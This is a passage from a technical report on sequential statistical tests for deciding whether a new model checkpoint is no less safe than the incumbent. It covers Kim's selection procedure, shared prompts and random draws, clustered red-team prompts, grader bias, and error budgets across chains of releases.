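The procedure runs as follows:

1. Take a first stage of n₀ observations from every system.
2. For each pair of systems, calculate S², the sample variance of the difference between their scores.
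3. Add δ/2 to every score of the standard. An alternative that is only as good as the standard now trails by δ/2, and one that is δ better leads by δ/2. The difference to detect, d, is therefore δ/2 in comparisons with the standard. It remains δ between two alternatives.
4. For each pair, set a = η(n₀ − 1)S²/d and λ = d/(2c), where c is a positive whole number that the experimenter chooses in advance and η is a constant explained below.
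5. Drop any system whose total trails another's by more than a − λr, or by any amount once r has passed a/λ.
6. If one system is left, select it. Otherwise, take one more observation from each remaining system and return to step 5.

The constant η allows for the fact that S² is only an estimate. With c = 1, λ is half of d, and Fabian's result gives an error probability of ½exp(−ad/σ²). Substituting the formula for a turns this into ½exp(−η(n₀ − 1)S²/σ²). For normal data, (n₀ − 1)S²/σ² has a known distribution, the chi-squared distribution with n₀ − 1 degrees of freedom. Averaging over it gives an error probability of ½(1 + 2η) raised to the power −(n₀ − 1)/2. Setting that equal to α and solving for η gives

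η = ½[(2α)^(−2/(n₀ − 1)) − 1].

This value is for a single alternative. With k alternatives run on the same inputs as the standard, α/k replaces α.

Kim also covers the case where the standard's average is already known, perhaps from long use, so the experimenter runs only the alternatives. A developer could treat the incumbent's 4% as known, but the relevant variance would then be that of the candidate's own outcomes, about 0.04, which is twice the variance of the paired difference. Kim notes that people may still want to run a known standard, because simulations estimate relative differences better than absolute performance.

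### From "better" to "no less safe"

If a developer used Kim's procedure unchanged, at least 95% of candidates exactly as safe as the incumbent would fail, because the first guarantee protects the standard in a tie. The remedy is to lower the incumbent's safety score by the margin before starting. A candidate that is δ less safe then ties with the lowered standard, and a candidate exactly as safe as the incumbent beats it by δ. The two guarantees become the ones a release decision needs:

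- If D is δ or more, the developer holds the candidate back with probability at least 1 − α.
- If D is zero or less, the developer releases it with probability at least 1 − α.

The developer lowers the incumbent's score by δ and step 3 raises it by δ/2, so the new checkpoint is compared with the incumbent's score minus δ/2. This is the midpoint of the indifference zone, half a point below the incumbent's score in the running example. Kim's procedure sets the same limit on the probability of each error, so a developer who wants 1% for false releases and 10% for false holds would have to apply 1% to both or change the shape of the triangle.

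### One candidate, worked through

Suppose the developer tests one candidate with c = 1 and a first stage of 500 prompts, and the estimated variance comes out at 0.02. Then η is 0.00464, and

a = 0.00464 × 499 × 0.02/0.005 ≈ 9.25
λ = 0.005/2 = 0.0025.

The triangle closes at 9.25/0.0025, so testing must end by about 3,700 prompts. If the developer had known the variance, a would have been 9.21 instead of 9.25, so estimating the variance seems to add almost nothing to that maximum.

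The running total rises by 0.005 with every prompt, falls by 1 with each harmful flip and rises by 1 with each helpful one. The developer releases the candidate if the total exceeds 9.25 − r/400, and holds it back if the total is below the negative of that number. In terms of flips, the rule is:

| Prompts so far | Release if | Hold if |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | helpful flips lead by 6 or more | harmful flips lead by 11 or more |
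| 1,000 | helpful flips lead by 2 or more | harmful flips lead by 12 or more |
| 2,000 | harmful flips lead by 5 or fewer | harmful flips lead by 15 or more |
| 3,000 | harmful flips lead by 13 or fewer | harmful flips lead by 17 or more |
| about 3,700 | harmful flips lead by 18 or fewer | harmful flips lead by 19 or more |

Wald's boundaries have the same centre line but stay 5.89 flips away from it. Kim's start further out and move inside Wald's after about 1,340 prompts. Under the normal approximation, Kim's procedure takes an average of about 1,170 prompts when D is 0 or δ, compared with 1,060 for Wald's test. In the middle of the zone, Kim's takes about 1,570 and Wald's takes 1,730. Kim's procedure also has a definite maximum number of prompts, so the developer doesn't need to add a cap that would increase false holds.

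A larger c makes the triangle longer and flatter. With c = 2, a falls to about 7.4, but the test can continue for nearly 6,000 prompts. Testing more candidates together also raises the maximum number of prompts. With five candidates, the error limit for each comparison falls to 1%, a rises to 15.8, and the maximum is about 6,300 prompts.

### When the first stage contains no flips

The example assumed that the first stage gave the right variance, but when failures are rare, that estimate may be badly wrong. At a flip rate of 2%, the chance of seeing no flips in 50 prompts is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. Every paired difference is then zero, so S² and a are both zero and the triangle has no width. The running total is 50 × 0.005, or 0.25, which is above zero, so the developer releases the candidate immediately.

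In the running example, a candidate that is one point less safe also has a 2% flip rate, so it too passes at this point 36% of the time, although the limit was 5%. Kim used a first stage of only ten observations in simulations with normal data. With ten prompts, there would be no flips 82% of the time. That probability falls to 13% with 100 prompts and 1.8% with 200, and is negligible with 500.

The constant η doesn't protect against this. For the same estimated variance, it would make the value of a only about 4% larger with a first stage of 50 than with one of 500. That is enough for normal data, where 50 observations estimate the variance to within about 20%. But 50 prompts contain one flip on average, so the count is often zero or two.

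Even a first stage of 500 prompts contains only about ten flips, so the estimated variance is typically off by about 30%. Kim's proof also relies on the sample mean and sample variance being independent, which is true of normal data but not of flips. If an unsafe candidate happens to produce few harmful flips in the first stage, its total looks good and the triangle is too narrow, both of which favour release. By a rough calculation, the false release probability in the running example is about 8% instead of 5%.

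The usual way to bring data closer to a normal distribution is to average them in batches and treat each average as one observation, as Goldsman, Kim and Nelson (2005) explain in *Statistical Selection of the Best System*. This works when observations are easy to collect. Here a batch would need about 500 prompts to contain ten flips, so a first stage of ten batches would take 5,000 prompts, more than the longest possible test in the worked example.

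*Extreme Population Selection under Multistage Sampling design With Applications* (2026) credits Kim and Nelson with removing the normality assumption in 2006. Dieker and Kim explain that the 2006 procedures keep updating the variance estimate as data arrive, and that the test then behaves as if the variance were known, but only in a suitable limit. In the kind of limit Kim and Nelson describe, δ and the true differences shrink towards zero and the test becomes ever longer. A test that ends after 1,170 prompts includes about 23 flips, so this limiting result offers little reassurance here. Later updates to the variance estimate also can't help a developer who has already released the candidate at prompt 50.

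A simpler remedy is to set a floor under the variance estimate. A developer who is confident that the flip rate is at most 4% can use 0.04 whenever S² is smaller, which prevents the triangle from becoming too narrow. If the true flip rate is 2%, however, testing an equally safe candidate takes about 2,470 prompts on average, roughly twice as many as before. The developer also needs some basis for the 4%, such as flip rates between earlier checkpoints.

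At the other extreme, the developer could assume only that every score lies between 0 and 1. *Guarantees on the Probability of Good Selection* (Eckman and Henderson, 2018) describes a simple rule by Even-Dar and colleagues that needs only this assumption. It takes (2/δ²)ln(2k/α) observations from each of k systems and selects the one with the highest average. For two checkpoints and a one-point margin, that is about 87,600 prompts each, compared with 540 for Bechhofer's rule. It needs so many more because it has to work for scores as variable as coin tosses and doesn't benefit from the two checkpoints nearly always agreeing.

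The betting test from the previous section also assumes only that scores are bounded, but it needs fewer prompts when the flip rate is low. With a well-chosen stake, it took about 1,320 prompts for an equally safe candidate, around 150 more than Kim's procedure takes with a correct variance. For rare failures, the extra prompts seem justified because the test's error limit holds at any flip rate. Kim's procedure is better suited to scores that are closer to normally distributed, such as average harm ratings over many prompts.

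### Correct selection and good selection

Eckman and Henderson (2018) raise a more basic objection in *Fixed-Confidence, Fixed-Tolerance Guarantees for Selection-of-the-Best Procedures*. Bechhofer's formulation guarantees a correct selection, meaning the best system, only when that system leads by at least δ. When the true gap is smaller, it guarantees nothing, and the procedure might select a poor system or never stop. An experimenter can't check which case applies, because the true gap is what the experiment is supposed to find out.

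They also argue that the formulation gives δ the wrong role. In Bechhofer's guarantee, δ only determines which problems the guarantee covers, whereas most people think of it as the loss they are willing to accept. An experimenter who wants to cover more problems may therefore choose a δ far below any loss that matters, which requires a much larger sample.

Their alternative is a guarantee on the probability of good selection. Whatever the true averages are, the experimenter must select a system within δ of the best with probability at least 1 − α. This implies Bechhofer's guarantee, because a system that leads all others by δ or more is the only good one.

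The reverse does not hold, even though having several good systems might seem to make it easier to pick one. Eckman and Henderson give a counterexample in which the experimenter selects the top scorer if it has a clear lead, and otherwise chooses at random from the systems ranked third or lower. With a large enough sample, a system that is truly δ better will nearly always have a clear lead, so Bechhofer's guarantee holds. But if two excellent systems are nearly tied, the experimenter rejects both.

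Nobody would use that rule, but the gap between the two guarantees also affects practical procedures. Eckman and Henderson report that the published proof of good selection for Kim and Nelson's 2001 procedure is incorrect, which leaves open whether the procedure guarantees good selection. Goldsman and colleagues show that Bechhofer's original rule always does, and *Efficient Ranking and Selection in Parallel Computing Environments* (2015) proves the same for a procedure that drops weak systems along the way. Edwards (1987), in *Extended-Paulson Sequential Selection*, had already obtained a stronger guarantee than the traditional one for equal, known variances, without increasing the sample size in the limit.

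#### With only two systems

The counterexample requires a third system that can be selected by mistake. With only two systems, if the true gap is at least δ, a correct selection is the same as a good selection, and if the gap is less than δ, both systems are good. Hong and Nelson's proof of good selection for their own procedure treats the second case as trivial for this reason. A two-system procedure with Bechhofer's guarantee therefore also has the stronger guarantee of good selection, as long as it always stops. Kim's procedure always stops because its triangular continuation region closes.

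The converted version of Kim's procedure guarantees more than good selection requires. If the candidate is half a point safer than the incumbent, keeping the incumbent counts as a good selection because it is within one point of the best, but the second guarantee limits the probability of keeping it to 5%. The objection to δ's double role also no longer applies, because the margin in a release test is the smallest loss that the developer refuses to accept. The guarantee still does not cover how often the developer will release a candidate inside the indifference zone, but a developer who finds that troubling has set the margin too high.

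Eckman and Henderson also discuss a Bayesian version, in which the experimenter starts with a probability distribution for the true averages, updates it with the data, and stops when some system is good with probability at least 1 − α. They consider it an advantage that the experimenter can recalculate this probability after every observation. For a release decision, however, the Bayesian guarantee applies across the range of candidates the developer expects to see, so it does not limit the probability of a false release for any particular one. If the developer starts with no preference among values of D and treats the data as normal, the Bayesian probability that D is below δ reaches 95% exactly when the ordinary non-inferiority test would pass. Stopping at that point means applying the ordinary test after every prompt, and a candidate exactly at the margin would eventually pass.

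#### With several candidates

The objection is valid again when a developer is choosing among several checkpoints. Kim's second guarantee applies only if the best candidate is at least δ better than every other candidate. Checkpoints saved a few hours apart in the same training run will rarely differ by that much, so the guarantee will often not apply.

The developer can avoid the problem by testing each candidate only against the incumbent. With five candidates and an error limit of 1% per test, the probability that any unacceptable candidate passes is at most 5%, however close together the candidates are. Each test again needs at most about 6,300 prompts. The developer can then use other criteria, such as capability or cost, to choose among the candidates that pass.

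## Theory: noise shared by the two checkpoints being compared

The calculations so far have used 0.02 as the variance of a paired difference. This variance is low because both checkpoints answer the same prompts and mostly succeed or fail together. A developer who ignores this correlation uses more prompts than necessary. Prompts can also share noise, for instance when several of them are variants of one request, which makes the results less certain than they would be with the same number of independent prompts. A developer who ignores this correlation between prompts releases unsafe candidates more often than the stated limit allows.

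### Running both checkpoints on the same prompts

Let A be the candidate's outcome on a prompt and B the incumbent's. The variance of their difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if the two checkpoints tend to fail on the same prompts. Görder and Kolonko (2018), in *Ranking and Selection*, explain that this is usual in simulations because a scenario that is difficult for one system tends to be difficult for all. A well-disguised harmful request is likewise hard for both checkpoints.

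An outcome that equals 1 with probability 4% has a variance of 0.04 × 0.96, or 0.0384. If the developer ran the checkpoints on separate sets of prompts, the covariance would be zero and the difference would have a variance of 0.0768. On shared prompts the difference has a variance of 0.02, which implies a covariance of 0.0284 and a correlation of 0.0284/0.0384, or about 0.74. The number of prompts a test needs is proportional to the variance of the difference, so sharing prompts cuts that number by a factor of 3.8. The fixed-size test needs 2,165 shared prompts, compared with about 8,310 separate prompts for each checkpoint.

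When the two scores are about equal, testing both models on the same questions reduces the number of questions needed by a factor of 1/(1 − correlation), so the reduction is largest for closely related models. Across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found a median factor of 2.15, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39.

Simulation engineers call this technique common random numbers because they run each system on the same random inputs. Chess-engine developers do something similar when they play each opening twice with colours reversed. A negative covariance would increase the variance of the difference, but Chen (2001), in *Using Common Random Numbers for Indifference-Zone Selection*, reports that most analysts consider such cases rare. When failures are rare, any increase is small anyway. If two checkpoints with 4%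 unsafe rates never failed on the same prompt, the variance would be 0.08, only 4% higher than with separate prompts.

#### Why the variance equals the flip rate

As noted for Wald's test, the average of X² is the flip rate, f. The exact variance of X is f − D². This equals f for an equally safe candidate and is 0.0199 instead of 0.02 at the margin.

Quinn McNemar used the same fact in 1947 to compare two proportions measured on the same subjects. Only subjects whose two outcomes differ help to decide whether the proportions are equal. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) apply this to language models in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, and show that removing every prompt on which the models agree leaves the power of the test unchanged. If a fraction f of the prompts remains, the average difference is multiplied by 1/f, and the two effects cancel. They therefore recommend dropping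 prompts on which the models are unlikely to differ.

This advice needs some care in a safety test. If the developer drops half the prompts and none of them would have flipped, D doubles, so the margin has to double too. More seriously, the developer can only guess which prompts will flip, usually from earlier checkpoints. The developer would therefore tend to drop requests that every earlier checkpoint refused, and a new failure on those may be the worst kind.

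Kotawala also describes an easy mistake in planning a paired test, which is to take the sample size for a single model from a standard calculator and multiply it by 1 − correlation. This uses the variance of one score instead of the variance of a difference, so it gives about half the required sample size. Three of the five formulas and tools Kotawala tried lead to this error. In the running example, the mistake would give a variance of 0.01.

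### Sharing the random draws as well

Sharing prompts does not reduce prediction noise, the variation between responses to one prompt. If the developer samples the two responses independently, their prediction variances both contribute to the variance of the difference. Wang found that their sum usually exceeds the variance due to the choice of prompts. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, the standard error from the choice of coding problems was about a sixth of that from sampling responses. Wang measured only whether answers were correct, so the proportions may differ for safety.

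Suppose prediction noise accounts for 0.015 of the 0.02 variance. If the developer averages five responses per prompt from each checkpoint, the variance falls to 0.005 + 0.015/5, or 0.008. The fixed-size test then needs about 870 prompts instead of 2,165, but each checkpoint has to produce about 4,330 responses. Averaging therefore helps when good prompts are scarce, but it makes the test more expensive if responses are the main expense.

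Lowering the temperature also reduces this noise, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against it because it changes the model under test. In one of the paper's examples, a model's average score on true-or-false questions rises from 2/3 to 3/4 when the temperature drops from one to zero. A model that complies with a borderline request 30% of the time might always refuse at temperature zero, and the test would miss failures that users see.

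A remedy that takes less computation is to use the same random draws for both checkpoints. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, point out that two identical copies of a model will disagree on some prompts if each has its own draws. In their method, the sampler adds a random number to the log probability of each possible next word and picks the word with the highest total. Both models get the same random numbers at each step, so two models with the same probabilities pick the same word. This doesn't change either model's distribution of responses, or D.

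Some prompts can be answered with a single word that either complies or refuses. If the incumbent complies with such a prompt 30% of the time and the candidate 35%, their outcomes differ 44% of the time with separate random draws. With shared draws, they differ only 5% of the time, the minimum for rates five points apart.

In an experiment on multiple-choice computer science questions, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed 40% fewer samples with shared draws to compare a small model with one three times its size. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models and almost disappeared for very different ones. It should be relatively large for a candidate fine-tuned from the incumbent. The proofs cover only single-word answers. In long responses, the two texts may diverge after the first different word, and sharing draws then does less to keep the outcomes alike, but the experiments on mathematics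 and programming problems also showed reductions.

### What a wrong variance does to Wald's test

Suppose the developer builds Wald's test assuming a variance of s², but the true variance is v times as large. Each prompt still adds δ(δ/2 − X)/s² to the running total, L. For a candidate at the margin, each step has mean −δ²/(2s²) and variance vδ²/s².

For normally distributed steps with a negative average, there is one positive number h for which the average of exp(hL) stays at 1 throughout the test. It is twice the size of the average step divided by the variance of a step, which here comes to 1/v. Let p be the probability that the test ends at +2.94, the boundary for release. Ignoring overshoot,

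p × exp(2.94/v) + (1 − p) × exp(−2.94/v) = 1,

and solving for p gives

false release probability = 1/(1 + exp(2.94/v)).

By symmetry, the probability of a false hold at D = 0 is the same. The running example gives these results:

| Assumed variance | True variance | v | Each error probability | Average prompts used | Average with the right variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0768 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.001% | 4,520 | 1,060 |
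| 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 5% | 1,060 | 1,060 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 2 | 19% | 740 | 2,120 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 4 | 32% | 415 | 4,240 |

The top row describes a developer who runs both checkpoints on the same prompts but calculates as if each had separate prompts. The test is then far stricter than intended and takes more than four times as many prompts as it should. If the assumed variance is too low, the test looks efficient because it ends early, but its error limits no longer hold. The calculator mistake halves the assumed variance, which gives v = 2 and a false release probability of 19%.

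Wald's test is more sensitive to this mistake than a fixed-size test because it stops before the average has settled, while the fixed-size test collects all its prompts. The ordinary fixed-size non-inferiority test releases a candidate at the margin 12% of the time when v = 2 and 21% of the time when v = 4.

### Prompts that resemble each other

The assumed variance is most likely to be too low when prompts come in groups. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that developers often generate red-team prompts, which are meant to provoke unsafe behaviour, from a modest number of templates. Responses to prompts from the same template tend to be alike. If each group, or cluster, has m prompts and any two results within it have correlation ρ, the variance of the overall average is larger than for independent prompts by a factor of

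v = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect, a term that *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work.

Suppose the developer writes 11 variants of each scenario, and the paired differences within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1, which would be easy to overlook in the data. If the 11 differences were independent, their total variance would be 11 × 0.02, or 0.22. The covariances add 11 × 10 × 0.1 × 0.02, or another 0.22. This doubles the variance, so v is 2, and a test designed for a 5% false release limit actually has a false release rate of 19%.

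Real evaluations can be more strongly clustered. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three sets of questions. Allowing for clusters multiplied the standard error by 1.10 on one reading-comprehension test, 1.88 on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, and 3.05 on another reading test. Squaring these ratios gives v of about 1.2, 3.5 and 9.3. If paired differences were as strongly clustered, Wald's test would make false releases 8%, 30% and 42% of the time. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark, each rule generates about 45 questions with a correlation of about 0.9, so the design effect is about 40 and more variants of the same rule's questions add almost no information.

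#### The correlation that matters

Those figures describe the scores of single models and can mislead when used to compare models. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), 20 responses to each of 120 prompts had a design effect of 5.9, so the 2,400 responses gave about as much information for estimating a single rate as 407 independent ones. But every model answered every prompt, so differences between prompts largely cancelled in comparisons between models. Applying the same correction to those comparisons would have widened their uncertainty, even though the shared prompts had reduced it.

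For a release test, ρ should therefore be the correlation between paired differences within a cluster. If a scenario is equally hard for both checkpoints, its variants raise both scores and the difference stays near zero. But if fine-tuning has taught the candidate to comply with one kind of request, most variants of that request will switch from refusal to compliance together. The correlation is highest for the candidates the test is meant to catch, so an estimate from earlier, harmless updates may be too low.

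Even a small correlation within clusters matters when the clusters are large. Kotawala compared nine neighbouring pairs of models on a benchmark with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Treating the questions as independent left four pairs unresolved, meaning that the benchmark was too small to reliably detect a gap of the observed size. Treating subjects as clusters raised the number of unresolved pairs to six. With about 860 questions per subject, a correlation of 0.01 would make v about 9.6.

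Whether harm categories should count as clusters depends on what the developer wants to conclude. If the developer cares only about the listed categories, they are not a sample from a larger set, so differences between them are not sampling noise. Templates should count as clusters because the developer could equally well have written others.

#### Remedies for clusters

The developer can estimate the right variance without knowing ρ. Miller's formula adds up the deviations of the paired differences from their average within each cluster, and then treats each total as one observation:

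standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over clusters of (total deviation in the cluster)²).

Confidence intervals based on cluster totals work well only with enough clusters. Hong and colleagues simulated strongly dependent data with 100 to 300 observations per cluster. Ordinary 95% intervals often contained the true value only 20% to 40% of the time. Intervals based on cluster totals contained it about 91% to 95% of the time, with the lowest figures when there were only 50 clusters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes another way to estimate the uncertainty, by repeatedly resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases.

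Changing the order of the prompts can remove much of the problem. Suppose the developer has 1,000 scenarios with 11 variants each. Running each scenario's variants one after another gives v = 2 from early in the test. If the developer instead shuffles all 11,000 prompts, each of the first 1,060 shares its scenario with only about one other on average, so v is about 1.1 at that point, which gives a false release probability of about 6%. Better still, the developer can run one variant of every scenario before running any second variants, and many tests will end before the second variants are needed.

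Results can also depend on those just before them. A red-teamer may adapt each prompt to whatever worked last time, or a server's behaviour may drift during the run. Malone, Kim and colleagues (2005), in *Performance of Variance Updating Ranking and Selection Procedures*, explain that such data require the long-run variance, which is n times the variance of an average of n results when n is large. If successive paired differences have correlation φ, those two apart have φ², and so on, then

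v = (1 + φ)/(1 − φ).

A correlation of 0.1 gives v = 1.22 and a false release probability of about 8%, while a correlation of one third gives v = 2. Running the prompts in random order removes dependence caused by their order, but not dependence caused by changes in the server. If the developer runs both checkpoints on each prompt at about the same time, a server change is more likely to affect both checkpoints equally.

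### Graders and test conditions

Some noise affects a whole evaluation at once. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on a coding benchmark between the setups with the most and fewest computing resources. The setup could similarly affect scores on a safety evaluation in which the model runs programs. Such a shift largely cancels if both checkpoints run under the same setup and respond to it in the same way, but not if the developer compares a new score with one measured under an older setup.

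The same applies to graders. Suppose an update makes the grader wrongly flag one more response in every hundred. If the developer grades both checkpoints after the update, both unsafe rates rise by about one point and D stays almost the same. If the incumbent's score is from before the update, the whole point goes into D. An equally safe candidate then appears to be at the margin, and Wald's test holds it back 95% of the time. A change in the other direction would let a candidate at the margin pass 95% of the time. Storing the incumbent's responses instead of its score lets the developer grade them again alongside the candidate's. (A reused score also creates correlation between successive tests, which matters along a chain of releases.)

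Even when the same grader scores both checkpoints, its mistakes cancel only if it makes them on both responses to a prompt. The grader from the beginning catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. If alarming words in the prompt cause the false flags, the grader flags both responses and there is no flip. If its mistakes on the two responses are independent, they raise the flip rate from 2% to about 6%, and a correctly designed test needs about three times as many prompts.

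The measured difference also shrinks to 0.90 − 0.02, or 0.88, of its true value. A candidate at the margin appears only 0.88 points worse, so the false release probability is about 10% even with the right variance. The developer can correct this by lowering the test's margin to 0.88 points if the grader's error rates are known and equal for both checkpoints.

#### Bias towards one checkpoint

Unequal error rates, as in the earlier example of a grader that handles the candidate's style better, are harder to deal with because they change the measured D. A bias of 0.25 points makes a candidate at the margin look only 0.75 points worse than the incumbent, and Wald's test releases it 19% of the time. A bias of 0.5 points raises that probability to 50%.

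Adding prompts does not remove the bias. A half-point bias makes the candidate appear to be exactly midway between 0 and δ, so if the error limits are equal, it passes half the time however strict they are. If the bias is larger, stricter limits make a false release more likely.

Asking the same grader again also adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 among repeated ratings of one item by one model. Ten ratings were therefore equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. If the correlation is ρ, any number of repeated ratings is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent ones.

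This limit also applies if the choice of grader shifts D by a random amount. If the shifts have a typical size of 0.45 percentage points, their variance is 0.00002. That is a thousandth of the variance of one paired difference, 0.02, so any two results from the same grader have a correlation of about 0.001. The whole test is then one cluster, and however many prompts it contains, it is worth at most 1,000 independent ones, less than half of what the fixed-size test needs.

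To find a bias towards one checkpoint, the developer needs labels from another source, such as people who don't know which checkpoint wrote each response. These reviewers need to check both the flips, about 20 per 1,000 prompts, and a random sample of prompts on which the labels agree. Checking only the flips would be less work, but it would miss the most dangerous case, in which the grader wrongly labels the candidate's response safe and correctly labels the incumbent's safe, so the prompt appears as "both safe". Comparing the incumbent with itself, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does to check for false alarms, can expose excess noise but can't reveal a preference for the candidate's style.

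### Which selection procedures allow for dependence

Kim's procedure from the previous section uses S², the sample variance of the difference between checkpoints, so it allows for correlation without the developer having to estimate it separately. If both checkpoints answer the same prompts, S² is smaller and the triangle shrinks. With several candidates, the limit of α/k per comparison could be raised to 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k) if the systems were independent. For five candidates and α = 5%, that is 1.02% instead of 1%, so allowing for dependence makes the limit only slightly stricter. Kim reports that a correlation above about 0.02 makes common random numbers worthwhile.

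However, Kim warns against treating the incumbent's unsafe rate as known while running only the candidates on a shared set of prompts, because an easy set makes all the candidates look safe, including the bad ones. If the incumbent runs on the same set, its score improves too, which mostly cancels the candidates' advantage.

Using the variance of the difference is not enough if that variance is poorly estimated. Malone and colleagues tested a version that updates the variance estimate as data arrive, on three systems with yes-or-no outcomes and a first stage of ten observations. As the correlation between systems rose from 0.05 to 0.5, the average number of observations fell from 475 to 245, but the rate of correct selection also fell, from 94.9% to 91.3%, against a target of 95%. A likely reason is that a short first stage contains few flips, and even fewer when the systems are more alike.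 When the variance estimate was exactly zero, Malone and colleagues took ten more observations at a time until it was positive. This prevents an immediate stop but can leave the estimate based on a single flip.

Yosef Rinott's 1978 two-stage procedure assumes independent systems. The experimenter calculates each system's sample size from that system's own variance. Sharing inputs across systems, known as using common random numbers, doesn't change that variance, so it saves no runs. In Chen's first experiment, with ten systems, the procedure took about 5,200 runs with common random numbers and 5,300 without. Chen proves that with two systems, common random numbers make a correct selection more likely.

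With three or more systems, the guarantee can fail. Rinott's proof relies on the systems being sampled independently, in which case comparisons with the best system tend to come out right or wrong together because they all share that system. Common random numbers can weaken or reverse that tendency. Chen expects them to help under suitable conditions but cannot guarantee it.

Barry Nelson and Frank Matejcik designed two procedures for dependent systems in *Using Common Random Numbers for Indifference-Zone Selection and Multiple Comparisons in Simulation*. One uses the Bonferroni inequality, which bounds the probability of at least one error by the sum of the separate error probabilities. Its guarantee holds under any dependence, but the procedure takes more observations than necessary when there are many systems. The other assumes sphericity, which means that the difference between any two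 systems has the same variance. The experimenter can then combine all pairs into one variance estimate and needs fewer observations.

For checkpoints, sphericity would require the same flip rate between every pair, which is unlikely. Suppose five candidates from one training run each flip on 2% of prompts against the incumbent but on only 0.5% against each other. Averaging over the five pairs that include the incumbent and the ten that don't gives a variance of 0.01, half the correct value for a release decision. In a fixed-size comparison designed to err 1% of the time, using half the necessary prompts raises the error rate to about 5%. Nelson and Matejcik describe the possible excess error as slight, while Kim warns of severe losses in correct selection. Kim's warning seems more accurate in this example. With only a few candidates, the Bonferroni version is the better choice because it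 requires few extra prompts.

### Betting when results are dependent

In the betting test, the expected profit of a bet depends only on the stake, δ and D, not on the correlation between the checkpoints. The false release limit therefore holds whether the checkpoints share prompts, random draws or neither. Correlation affects only how quickly the test finishes. With separate prompts and a stake suited to them, an equally safe candidate would take about 4,600 prompts to pass, compared with 1,320 on shared prompts.

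Correlation between prompts can break the guarantee, which requires every bet to have no expected profit given all earlier results. If the developer runs the 11 variants of a scenario in succession and the first produces a helpful flip, the next ones are more likely to produce one too, and their expected X may be well below δ. A bet that would be fair on a fresh scenario then has an expected profit.

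In the extreme case, all 11 variants of a scenario always have the same result. Suppose a candidate at the margin produces a harmful flip on 1.5% of scenarios and a helpful one on 0.5%. With a stake of 0.42, each helpful flip multiplies the wealth by 1.42, so nine in a row raise it from 1 to more than 20. A single scenario with 11 helpful flips is therefore enough for release. The candidate is released if the first scenario to flip is helpful, which has a probability of 25%. It is also released if the first 65 scenarios contain no flips, which has a probability of 27%. TheTotal probability of false release is at least 45%, compared with a limit of 5%.

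The developer can fix this by betting once per cluster, running all the variants of a scenario and using the average of their paired differences in place of X. The average still lies between −1 and 1, and if the developer draws scenarios independently from the target population, its expected value is D regardless of the results on earlier scenarios. Dependence within a scenario no longer matters because the developer doesn't bet between variants. If scenarios have different numbers of variants, the developer can multiply each stake by the scenario's size divided by the largest size, so that the test still concerns the unsafe rate per prompt.

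With 11 variants and a correlation of 0.1, the average for one scenario has a variance of 0.02 × 2/11, or about 0.0036. At a stake of 0.9, an equally safe candidate passes after roughly 400 scenarios, or 4,400 prompts. With one variant per scenario, it would pass after about 1,320 scenarios and as many prompts. A developer with plenty of scenarios should therefore use one variant of each, while one with only a few hundred can partly make up for the shortage by running more variants.

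## Theory: error and drift along a chain of checkpoints

Every guarantee so far covers a single release decision. A developer who updates a model every few weeks makes many such decisions, each starting from the result of the last, and every test adds another chance of a false release. The model can also become steadily less safe without any false release, because each test allows a small loss of safety.

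### One error budget for many releases

Suppose twenty candidates in a row are each exactly one point less safe than the checkpoint they would replace, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the developer holds back all twenty with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one false release is 64%. Zhang and colleagues simulated a developer who tests 100 harmful candidates, each at an error limit of about 5%, and releases one that passes. The developer released a harmful candidate in 97.5% of trials.

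The remedy is an error budget. The developer chooses a limit α for the whole series and gives each test its own smaller limit, so that

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ α.

This keeps the chance of any false release at or below α, however the tests depend on each other, by the Bonferroni inequality (also called the union bound). If two errors tend to happen together, the sum of the limits counts both, so it overstates the chance of at least one error. Statisticians call the procedure Alpha-Spending, and *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) gives the same justification for using it with dependent tests.

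With twenty planned releases and a 5% budget, each test could have a limit of 0.25%. If the number of releases is unknown, the developer can give test i a limit of α/(i(i + 1)), or 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on. These limits never add up to more than 5%, because 1/(i(i + 1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1), so all but the first and last terms of the sum cancel.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, apply such a budget to systems that modify themselves. A Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its own program only after finding a formal proof that the change is useful. Nobody can easily produce such proofs for neural networks, so Wu and colleagues require statistical evidence instead. Their procedure has five steps:

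1. Choose a candidate by any method, using development data.
2. Freeze the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
3. Reserve a limit αᵢ from the budget before seeing any test results.
4. Collect fresh paired results and adopt the candidate only if it passes at that limit.
5. Count the reserved limit as spent, even if the candidate failed or the test broke off halfway.

The proof requires each test to be valid given everything that happened before it. A useless candidate then passes test i with probability at most αᵢ, and by the union bound, the probability that any useless candidate passes is at most the sum of the αᵢ. The tests need not be independent. The developer may design the seventh candidate in response to the sixth test, as long as the seventh test uses fresh data.

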